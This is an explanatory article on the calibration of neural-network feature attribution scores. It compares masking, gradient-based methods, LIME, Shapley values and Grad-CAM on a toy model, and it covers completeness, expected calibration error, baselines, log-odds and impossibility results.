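# Calibration of feature attribution scores in neural networks

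## What attribution scores and calibration are

Feature attribution is a group of techniques for explaining a single output of a neural network. An attribution method takes the network and one input, and returns a number for each part of that input, such as a region of an image, a word of a text, or a column in a row of data. This number, the attribution score, should measure how important that part was for the output. Some methods also score parts of the network itself, such as individual neurons. For images, software usually displays the scores as a heatmap laid over the picture, often with red for parts that raise the output and blue for parts that lower it.

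Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "dog", and the heatmap gives the dog's head a score of 0.8 and its collar 0.4. The head apparently mattered more than the collar, but most readers will infer more than that from the numbers. They may assume that the head had twice the effect, that covering it would lower the output by 0.8, or that there is an 80 percent chance it matters at all. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, phrases the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" Calibration concerns the second half, whether the size of a score agrees with something measurable.

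### A model small enough to check by hand

Nobody can verify the scores of a large network with pencil and paper, so it helps to have a toy model whose workings are in plain view. Take

f = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3bc

where a, b and c are features that are either present (1) or absent (0). Feature a adds 0.4 on its own. Features b and c add 0.3 between them, and only when both are there, much as two words may carry a meaning together that neither has alone. The input to explain has all three features, so f = 0.8. The baseline, meaning the input that counts as "everything absent", has none of them, so f = 0.1. The features together therefore account for a rise of 0.7.

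Masking a feature means replacing it with its baseline value. In the toy model, this means setting a 1 to 0. In an image, it may mean blurring a region or painting it black or grey, and in a text, swapping a word for a placeholder.

### How the main methods produce their numbers

The most direct method masks one feature, runs the model again and records the drop in output:

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i masked)

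Masking a takes the toy model from 0.8 to 0.4, a drop of 0.40. Masking either b or c removes the whole bc term and takes the output to 0.5, a drop of 0.30. The scores (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) add up to 1.00, although the features raised the output by only 0.70, because the 0.3 from the bc term is counted for both b and c. The scores also depend on how much of the input one masks at a time. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) slid grey squares of different sizes over one image and got different heatmaps, which concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large.

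Masking needs one run of the model for every feature, which is slow for an image with thousands of pixels. Gradient × input is much cheaper. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, and a single backward pass through the network yields all the slopes at once. The method multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

score of feature i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

If the toy features may take values between 0 and 1, the slopes at the input are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the scores equal the masking drops because the toy model is linear in each feature taken separately. Most networks are not. Sarpong and Commey give the function 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs steeply from x = 0 and is almost flat by x = 1. The output rises by 0.993 between those points, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so gradient × input understates the effect by a factor of about 30.

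Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, deals with such flat stretches by averaging the slope along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

This recovers the full 0.993 for 1 − e^(−5x). In the toy model, all three features equal t at a fraction t of the way along the line. The slope with respect to b is 0.3t, so its average over the line is 0.15. The scores are (0.40, 0.15, 0.15). In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 gradient calls.

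*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one. LIME masks random subsets of the input's features, records the complicated model's output each time, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which features were present. Samples that resemble the original input get more weight in the fit, and a cap on the number of features keeps the explanation short. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores. For images, the features are "super-pixels", patches of similar neighbouring pixels, which are masked by greying them out.

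LIME's scores depend on how quickly a sample's weight falls as more features are masked. Fitting LIME to the toy model on all eight combinations of a, b and c, with a sample's weight halved for each masked feature, gives scores of (0.40, 0.20, 0.20). The scores for b and c would be 0.15 each if all the weights were equal, and would approach 0.30 if nearly all the weight were on lightly masked samples.

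Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Write v(S) for the output when only the features in a set S are present, and d for the number of features. The score is then

score of feature i = Σ w(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

and the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. The weights have a simple meaning. Add the features to the baseline one at a time, in random order, and note how much the output rises when feature i arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that rise over all orders. The toy model has six orders. Feature a adds 0.4 in every one of them. Feature b adds 0.3 in the three orders where c is already there and nothing in the other three, which averages to 0.15. By the same reasoning c gets 0.15, so the Shapley values are (0.40, 0.15, 0.15).

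An exact calculation needs 2^d values of v, which becomes infeasible beyond about 20 features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed the version known as SHAP and ways to approximate it. SHAP defines v(S) as the expected output given only the features in S, rather than replacing each absent feature with a single value. One approximation, Kernel SHAP, is a LIME-style linear fit with sample weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

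Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of small filters. The last of these layers holds a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern. As Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, define it, the method averages the gradient of the class score over each map Aᵏ to get a weight αₖ, adds up the weighted maps, and sets every negative value to zero:

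heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

For the networks in the Grad-CAM paper, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, and software then stretches the grid to cover the image. The toy model has no convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM can't produce scores for it.

| Method | a | b | c | Sum | Sum always equals 0.8 − 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature masking | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | No |
| Gradient × input | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | Only for certain models |
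| LIME, weight halved per masked feature | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Only with certain weights |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Shapley values | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | Yes |

In all five rows, a ranks first and b ties with c, but the size of a's lead varies. Its score is 1.33 times that of b under masking, 2 times under this version of LIME, and 2.67 times under Shapley values. The arithmetic is correct in every row, but a reader who concluded from the LIME scores that a is "twice as important" as b would be reporting a consequence of the sample weights. In real networks, even the order varies. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation).

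### Completeness

The last column of the table concerns a property called completeness. A method has it if the scores always add up to the output minus the baseline output:

Σ scores = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness is also called efficiency, local accuracy or summation to delta. Shapley values satisfy it because adding the features one at a time, in any order, produces changes in output that sum to the difference between the final output and the baseline output. Averaging over orders keeps the same total. Integrated gradients satisfies it because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the gradient along a line from the baseline to the input gives the difference in output between them.

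The other methods have this property only in some cases or not at all. Single-feature masking lacks it, as the sum of 1.00 shows. Gradient × input has it, relative to an all-zero baseline, when the model is linear. Ancona and colleagues prove equivalences which imply that the same is true for networks built from ReLUs, the most common kind of artificial neuron, without constant bias terms. LIME has the property only if the fit is constrained to satisfy it. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are heuristic choices and can violate it, whereas Kernel SHAP gives infinite weight to the sample with every feature present and the sample with none, so the linear model must match the output at both. Grad-CAM lacks the property because it discards negative values and works on an intermediate layer.

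Completeness is a weak constraint on the size of attribution scores because it fixes their total but not how that total is divided among the features. Scores of (0, 0, 0.70) for the toy model would satisfy it too. Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness clearly desirable when people use a network's output "in a numeric sense", for example to estimate an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label. Their paper also includes a less contrived example of different scores with the same total. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with the input at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 and the baseline at zero, integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, while Shapley values give each feature one half. Both methods satisfy completeness here, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them is somewhat subjective.

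The scores also depend on the baseline. If b were already present in the toy baseline, integrated gradients would give scores of (0.40, 0, 0.30), which again sum to 0.70. The score for b would fall from 0.15 to 0 even though the model and the input are the same.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) helps explain where these differences come from. It shows that, if the model is smooth enough, any method with completeness and two other standard properties equals gradient × input plus a remainder, which is zero when the model is linear. In the toy model, the remainder is zero for feature a and −0.15 for each of b and c, the two features that interact. When features act independently and linearly, the methods agree on the size of the scores and a reader is unlikely to misread them, but neural networks are useful largely because they also model interactions and nonlinear effects.

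Even when a method's scores add up to the change in the model's output, the plotted scores may not. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) observe in *Re-Calibrating Feature Attributions for Model Interpretation* that scores from integrated gradients and related methods often switch between positive and negative from one pixel to the next, so people plot absolute values to get a sensible picture. Absolute values no longer add up to the change in output, and taking them also changes the ranking of the pixels.

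### Calibration in classifiers

The word "calibration" comes from the study of probability forecasts. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, uses the weather as an example: of the days for which a forecaster announces a 70 percent chance of rain, about 70 percent should turn out rainy. A classifier makes forecasts of this kind too. It gives each possible class a probability, and the highest of them serves as its confidence in the label it picks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

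P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. Out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, in other words, 80 should be correct. The definition is about groups of predictions. A single prediction is right or wrong, and nobody can tell from it alone whether 0.8 was the proper confidence.

A reliability diagram shows how well calibrated a classifier is by grouping its predictions into bins of similar confidence and plotting each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for two image classifiers, an old five-layer network and a then-current 110-layer one. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network stayed near the diagonal.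 That finding describes the networks of 2017, and *VOLTA* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which two newer designs, the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, combined high accuracy with good calibration.

The usual one-number summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. For n predictions in bins B₁, B₂ and so on, it is

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − average confidence(Bₘ)|

The factor |Bₘ| / n is the share of predictions that fall in the bin. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that without it the measure would be biased, because the bins hold different numbers of cases. Pavlovic works through an example with nine predictions, which occupy three bins:

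| Confidence range | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.867 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.104. A perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of 0. Most of the error comes from the top bin, where the classifier is overconfident. It is slightly underconfident in the middle bin.

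The ECE depends on the choice of bins. Halving their width raises the ECE of the same nine predictions to 0.18 or 0.24, depending on which side of a boundary the prediction with confidence 0.70 falls. Wide bins can hide errors completely. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) describes a bin in which half the cases have a predicted probability of 0.35 and the other half 0.65, while the true frequency is 0.5 for both halves. The average prediction is 0.5, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every prediction in it is off by 0.15. Nine predictions are far too few for a real test, but the choice of bins also affects large tests, including any that apply this method to attribution scores.

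A model can rank outcomes perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a model forecasts rain for ten days, giving 0.9 to each of the five days when it rains and 0.6 to each of the five dry days. Its ranking is perfect because every wet day scores higher than every dry one. But it always rains after a forecast of 0.9 and never after a forecast of 0.6, so the gaps between forecast and frequency are 0.1 and 0.6, and the ECE, computed with the frequency of rain in place of accuracy, is 0.35. More generally, squaring or halving every forecast changes the probabilities but keeps their order. A model can also be well calibrated but unable to rank. Pavlovic describes a set of ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and a model that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time. Its ECE is zero, although it doesn't distinguish the cats from the other three pictures.

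### From classifiers to attribution scores

Papers on attribution use "calibration" in several senses. The sense relevant to the heatmap is how the size of scores compares with measured effects. Another is whether the classifier's confidence stays accurate when part of the input is masked. A third is coverage, meaning how often an interval stated around a score contains the value it is meant to capture. Such intervals are useful because, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) stresses, LIME's scores depend on a random sample. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) use the term for predicting a model's errors from scores. They fed LIME scores to a second classifier, which predicted whether a question-answering model had answered adversarial questions correctly. It was right 70.3 percent of the time, against 63.6 percent without the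 scores. Yang and colleagues "re-calibrate" integrated gradients by replacing the method's fixed baseline with one derived from the model's own gradients.

When calibration compares sizes, the attribution score replaces confidence, and the measured change in output that the score is meant to predict, called the reference effect, replaces accuracy. Scores are calibrated if they equal their reference effects on average. They are proportional if only their ratios match those of the reference effects. Proportional scores can justify the claim that one feature is twice as important as another, but not the claim that a feature's effect is a drop of 0.8 in the output.

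Suppose someone reads the toy model's Shapley values as forecasts of the drop caused by masking each feature alone. The forecast for a is exact, at 0.40 against a drop of 0.40. The forecasts for b and c are half the true figure, at 0.15 against a drop of 0.30. The scores rank the features correctly but are neither calibrated nor proportional to that effect. The error is in interpreting the scores this way, because a Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every order of adding the features, while masking measures the effect of removing one feature with the rest in place. Anyone testing the size of a score therefore has to specify first which effect it should match.

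## Deciding what a score should predict

How closely a score has to match an effect depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. For the dog heatmap, the weakest conclusion is that the head mattered more than the collar, which is a claim about order. A claim about ratio adds that the head mattered twice as much, and a claim about amount states the size of the effect. A claim about probability treats the score as the probability of an event, such as the label changing when someone covers the head.

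Scores that equal the effects also have the right ratios, and scores that are a positive multiple of the effects also have the right order. Neither implication holds in reverse. Interpreting a score as a probability means treating it as an amount that should equal a frequency, which also requires defining the event and the cases in which to count it.

### What processing does to the scores

A claim about the order of scores stays true under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores. A claim about their ratios stays true only if the transformation multiplies every score by the same positive constant. A claim about amounts or probabilities stays true only if the scores don't change.

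Heatmap software usually transforms the scores before displaying them, partly because different methods produce numbers on very different scales. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) rescales the maps of several methods before averaging them, because PolyCAM's large values would otherwise outweigh SmoothGrad's small ones. The table shows the results of applying some common operations to the Shapley values of the toy model f = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3bc.

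| Processing | a | b | c | Order kept? | Ratios kept? | Amounts kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute values | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Only if no score is negative | Only if no score is negative | Only if no score is negative |
| Division by the sum | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.21 | If the sum is positive | If the sum is positive | No |
| Min-max scaling | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No | No |
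| Softmax | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Yes | No | No |
| Softmax after multiplying by 10 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.07 | Yes | No | No |

Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score from every score and divides by the range, so the lowest always becomes 0 and the highest 1. Here it sets b and c to 0, although together they account for 0.30 of the output's rise. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a variant that replaces the maximum with the 99th percentile and sets everything above it to 1. This keeps a few extreme pixels from turning the rest of the map black, but it gives the top one percent of pixels the same score, so even their order is lost. Scaling each image separately also means that an image in which nothing matters much still gets a pixel with a score of 1. In the experiments of *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a method that maps where a network detects a given concept, per-image scaling substantially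 raised the activation on images without the concept.

Softmax replaces each score s with eˢ and divides by the total, which turns differences between scores into ratios. The difference of 0.25 between a and b becomes a ratio of 1.28, or 12.2 if one first multiplies the scores by 10. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) applies softmax to a real heatmap with several multipliers. The resulting maps range from diffuse to tightly focused, although the ranking of the pixels is the same in all of them. Softmax and division by the sum both yield numbers that add up to 1, as probabilities do, but these numbers are not based on counts of any event.

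### Two definitions of proportional scores

Two papers have written down what it would take for a ratio claim to be true. Gomez and colleagues call a map "perfectly calibrated" if, for any two of its elements,

score₁ / score₂ = v₁ / v₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the impacts of the two elements on the class score. Despite the name, the condition does not concern amounts, and scores of 8 and 4 satisfy it as well as 0.8 and 0.4 do. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, define "proportional sensitivity", which requires a feature's score to be directly proportional to the change in output that the feature induces. They point out that multiplying a map by a constant leaves its ratios intact while adding a constant does not. They then added 5 or 10 percent of the maximum to every pixel of a heatmap, and the standard tests, which use only the order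 of the scores, rated the altered maps the same as the original. In the toy model, adding 0.04 to each Shapley value lowers the ratio of a to b from 2.67 to 2.32.

The definitions are almost equivalent. The ratio version fails when an effect is zero, and read literally it would accept a map with every sign reversed. More seriously, neither "impact" nor "the change the feature induces" specifies how to measure the effect. To test a map, Gomez and colleagues mask its areas one after another, from the highest score to the lowest, and record the drop at each step. In the toy model, the drops are 0.40 for a, 0.30 for whichever of b and c is masked next, and 0 for the last one. A method that gives b and c equal scores can never produce scores proportional to those drops.

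### One feature, several effects

Feature b has a third candidate for a reference effect, besides the drop of 0.30 from masking it and its Shapley value of 0.15. This is the rise from adding b alone to the baseline, which is 0. Over all three features, these rises sum to only 0.40, while the masking drops sum to more than the actual change of 0.70. The Shapley values sum to 0.70, but switching b on or off in the toy model always changes the output by 0.30 or 0, never by 0.15. Scores can therefore satisfy completeness without each being an effect that someone could observe by changing one feature.

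Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, prove that one-at-a-time effects can add up to less or more than the total effect. They measure each effect as the change in an applicant's log-odds of default when a lender who already knows the rest of the credit record learns one more field. If two fields record the same missed payment, each adds nothing once the other is known, so both effects are zero even though the missed payment matters. If two fields are informative only in combination, learning either one after the other provides all of the evidence, so the two effects add up to twice the total.

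### Baselines and replacement values

The reference effect also depends on what replaces a masked feature. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) compares integrated gradients for the same network under different baselines and concludes that neither map is wrong, because each measures importance relative to a different baseline. A variable can seem important merely because its value is far from the baseline.

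Credit decisions show that the choice of comparison group can change the order of attribution scores as well as their size. US lenders who decline an applicant must give specific reasons or disclose the right to obtain them. The rule's official interpretation lists ways to select these reasons, including comparing the applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. Delinquency contributed most to the gap in the model's scores when the comparison group was a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. For the same applicant and model, revolving credit contributed most when the group was passing applicants with similar delinquency histories, who used 27 percent of their credit on average.

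An alternative to a single fixed baseline is to draw replacement values at random and average the results. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews methods that average integrated gradients over baselines sampled from the data, as well as an alternative that defines "no information" as the point where the model's output is most uncertain. Averaging makes the scores less dependent on any one baseline, but someone still has to choose the distribution. If the replacement for b is present half the time, masking b lowers the toy model's output by 0.15 on average. This drop happens to equal the Shapley value of b, but the two measure different things. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the choice of baseline also strongly affects which attribution method performs best in masking tests.

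Replacing features with random values also requires deciding whether those values should depend on the features that stay. Here x_S denotes the features that stay, and X denotes a random input from the data.

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Marginal sampling draws replacement values without regard to the features left unchanged, so it can produce combinations that never occur. Conditional sampling draws only values compatible with the unchanged features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent.

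Shapley values computed with conditional sampling can credit inputs that the model ignores. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a model that returns y² and ignores its other input, x. In nearly all the data y is 1 or 2, and the input to explain is a rare case with x = 5 and y = 5. The output is 25, against an average of about 2.5. With conditional sampling, x and y each receive 11.25, because knowing that x is 5 is enough to infer that y is 5 too. The paper found the same effect in real data on 442 diabetes patients, where a linear model ignored seven of its ten variables and conditional Shapley values credited all seven. Shapley values with a fixed baseline gave those seven variables zero.

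An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden characteristic should therefore avoid conditional sampling. Conditional sampling suits a lender who wants to know what a characteristic indicates about default, and Sudjianto and Burakov choose it for that purpose. They also treat balance, credit limit and utilisation as a single feature because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so replacing only one of the three would create a record that no applicant could have.

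Masked inputs are often unlike anything the model saw in training. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, point out that LIME scores and Shapley values are both fixed linear summaries of the model's outputs on masked inputs, and show that the probabilities in those outputs are often miscalibrated. A carefully specified effect can correctly measure a drop of 0.30 in the model's probability for a class, but this doesn't establish that the class has become 30 percentage points less likely given what remains of the input.

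### Probability or log-odds

Classifiers usually compute log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), or something similar, and convert them to probabilities in the last step. In the toy model, masking a lowers the probability by 0.40 and the log-odds by 1.79, while masking b lowers them by 0.30 and 1.39. The ratio of a's effect to b's is 1.33 in probability and 1.29 in log-odds. These ratios are close because the model's outputs here are far from 0 and 1.

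When a predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, a large change in log-odds can be a small change in probability. Delaunay (2026) gives the example of a prediction that rests on two redundant cues in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* Removing one cue lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a substantial loss of evidence, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

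Choosing between probability and log-odds doesn't affect the order of features masked one at a time in a single input, because log-odds always rise with probability. The choice can change the order when effects are compared across inputs. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 is smaller than a fall from 0.60 to 0.40 in probability (0.09 against 0.20) but larger in log-odds (2.40 against 0.81). *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) plotted scores for many inputs, and the order of the important features differed between the two units.

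*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends log-odds because attribution methods divide an output into a sum and probabilities are inherently non-additive. The evidence that log-odds are better in general is weak. Delaunay ran Kernel SHAP with both log-odds and probabilities on language models that return probabilities over a fixed set of answers. Log-odds brought no consistent benefit on natural text. On planted rules, they did better when either of two cues was sufficient and the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and worse when both cues had to be present. In practice, the choice depends on how the reader will use the score, and someone who acts on the probability needs effects measured in probability.

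The unit, such as log-odds or probability, also has to be chosen before averaging over replacement values. Sudjianto and Burakov consider a case where the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. The average log-odds is 2, but the average probability corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

### One input or an average

A score may describe one input or a whole dataset. Suppose c is present in half of the inputs that contain b. Masking b then lowers the output by 0.30 in those inputs and by 0 in the others, or 0.15 on average. A global score of 0.15 would be calibrated over the dataset but wrong for every input in it. Averaging over orders and averaging over replacement values also gave 0.15 for b, so a score of 0.15 with no further description could mean any of the three. Opposite effects can also cancel in an average. In the credit simulation of Sudjianto and Burakov, a long credit history counts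 for or against an applicant depending on how much credit the applicant uses, and an average over applicants could hide this effect.

### The limits of one number per feature

Some questions have no correct answer in the form of one number per feature, whichever effect one picks. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study how well the sum of the scores in a subset of features can predict the output when only that subset is present. The error for a subset S is

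insertion error = |f(x_S) − f(baseline) − Σ scores in S|

and the total error adds this up over all subsets. In the toy model, b and c should count for 0 separately and 0.30 together, which no pair of numbers can manage. Their errors add up to at least 0.30 without a and at least 0.30 with it, so the total can't fall below 0.60. The Shapley values reach that minimum. The drops from masking features one at a time have a total error of 1.80.

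*Sum-of-Parts* proves a lower bound on the total error of networks designed to compute their prediction as a sum of separate contributions, one per feature, when the true output is the sum of two products that share some features. In numerical calculations, the smallest possible error grew exponentially with the number of features. If each contribution can come from a group of features instead, m groups are enough to bring the error to zero for a polynomial with m terms. In the toy model, the groups are a, with a score of 0.40, and {b, c}, with a score of 0.30. However, the reader then has to keep track of groups, and the score of {b, c} no longer shows how much belongs to b.

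The impossibility results of Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, address a different use of scores: inferring how the model responds when one feature moves a little from its current value. They cover every method that satisfies completeness and is also linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify. The theorems assume that

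- the feature can vary continuously around its current value
- the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest
- the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can.

Under these assumptions, any score is compatible with any local behaviour of the model. A user who sees only the score therefore can't tell whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output, and no test based on the score is guaranteed to beat guessing. For example, with a single feature and a fixed baseline, completeness requires the score to equal f(x) − f(x′), which can be the same whether f is rising or falling at x.

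This is a worst-case result, and scores might be more reliable on real networks. But Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence that the problem is not confined to contrived models. For the simple family axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the score has the wrong sign for the local slope 25 to 50 percent of the time. They also trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. In almost all experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at identifying which direction to move a feature and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. A study of clinical trials made a similar mistake in practice, taking near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival.

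Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask more generally whether an explanation narrows down what the model could predict for other inputs. SHAP scores do not narrow this down at all for decision trees of unlimited depth, but they do for trees of limited depth. Gradients are informative only if the model's slope can't change arbitrarily fast. The usefulness of the scores therefore depends partly on knowing that the model is simple.

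A defender of attribution scores can reply that a score only has to match the effect it is meant to measure, and one case in Günther and colleagues supports this. When a model is a sum of functions gⱼ of single features, the SHAP score of feature j is exactly gⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of gⱼ. The score therefore correctly measures how much the feature's current contribution differs from its average contribution. If the functions gⱼ may be arbitrarily complicated, the same score is provably uninformative about other predictions. The impossibility theorems rule out only the use of scores for those other predictions, so a score can still be perfectly calibrated for the effect it is meant to measure.

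*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that for some classifiers, Shapley values rank provably irrelevant features above relevant ones. A feature is relevant here if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that later work has extended such examples to regression and to differentiable models. It is reasonable to want to know which features are relevant in this sense, but Shapley values are the wrong tool for finding out. Even a claim about the order of features therefore needs a stated reference to judge that order against.

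Based on their theorems, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then querying the model directly. If a model's output changes no faster than its input, their formula requires five evaluations to test whether a 5 percent change in one feature can move the output by more than 1 percent, with a 92 percent chance of detection and no false alarms. Testing ten features jointly takes about 20,000 evaluations. Because broad questions require so many, people still want scores that predict what direct measurement would find.

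### From intended use to required claim

| Intended use | Claim needed | Reference effect to name |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which features to inspect first | Order | Drop from masking each feature alone |
| List the main reasons for declining a loan | Order | Contribution to the gap from a stated comparison group |
| Say that one feature mattered twice as much as another | Ratio | Any stated effect, in stated units |
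| Compare a feature's importance across inputs | Ratio, with the same scaling for every input | The same effect, measured in each input |
| Divide an insurance premium among its causes | Amount, with completeness | Average rise over all orders, from a stated baseline |
| Predict the output after removing a feature | Amount | Drop from masking it, with a stated replacement |
| Decide whether to raise or lower a feature | Amount, or at least its sign | Change in output for a step of stated size |
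| Give the chance that removing a feature changes the label | Probability | Frequency of label changes in a stated set of cases |

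## When a score can be read as a probability

A number is a probability only if it refers to an event that either happens or doesn't in each of a stated set of cases. To check the number, someone must also be able to see whether the event happened, as anyone can with a forecast of rain.

Scores can lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 without being probabilities. In the toy model f = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3bc, the normalised Shapley values are 0.57 for a and 0.21 each for b and c. These values are the inputs' shares of the rise in the output, not frequencies.

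Suppose the model labels an input "dog" whenever f is above some threshold, and the event of interest is that masking one feature alone changes the label. Masking a lowers f from 0.8 to 0.4, and masking either b or c lowers it to 0.5.

| Threshold for "dog" | Masking a | Masking b | Masking c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Label changes | Label changes | Label changes |
| 0.45 | Label changes | No change | No change |
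| 0.35 | No change | No change | No change |

The shares are the same in all three rows, but the number of features that can change the label falls from three to none. These events don't exclude one another, so their probabilities need not add up to 1.

Attention weights have the same problem. Many language models average the representations of words or sentences, using positive weights from a softmax that add up to 1. A sentence with a weight of 0.6 gets 60% of the total weight on every run, rather than being used in six runs out of ten. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) compared the weights in text classifiers with an observable event, a change in the predicted label. The experiment set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others and recorded whether the label changed, then did the same for a randomly chosen weight. The results tentatively supported attention as a guide to importance,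 but in many cases neither removal changed the label, even though these models usually spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences.

### CALM and the location of the cue

Some attribution methods define their scores as probabilities. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) proposes one such method, class activation latent mapping (CALM), to replace class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. CAM takes the grid of values that a network averages to score a class, sets the negative values to zero and divides the rest by the maximum. Kim and colleagues object that they can't explain the resulting number to a user. The number also depends on an arbitrary constant, because adding the same amount to every class's grid changes the map but not the model's probabilities.

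CALM rebuilds the last layers of the network around the assumption that the cue for recognising an image lies at one location z in the grid. One branch outputs p(z | x), the probability of each location. Another outputs p(y | x, z), the probability of class y if the cue is at z. The attribution score is their product:

score of location z = p(y, z | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The score at location z is the probability, given the input x, that the cue was at z and the class was y. The scores over all locations add up to p(y | x), the network's probability for the class.

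The training data contain images and class labels but no cue locations, so Kim and colleagues tried two ways of training. Marginal likelihood training raises p(y | x) for the correct class but doesn't directly constrain how the network divides it among locations. Expectation-maximisation (EM) uses the current network to estimate where the cue was, given the image and its correct class, and then trains the network towards that estimate. Suppose the grid has only two locations, with p(z | x) equal to 0.7 and 0.3, and p(dog | x, z) equal to 0.9 and 0.2. The scores are 0.63 and 0.06, and their sum, 0.69, is the probability of "dog". EM would use 0.63 / 0.69 = 0.91 and 0.06 / 0.69 = 0.09 as its targets for the two locations.

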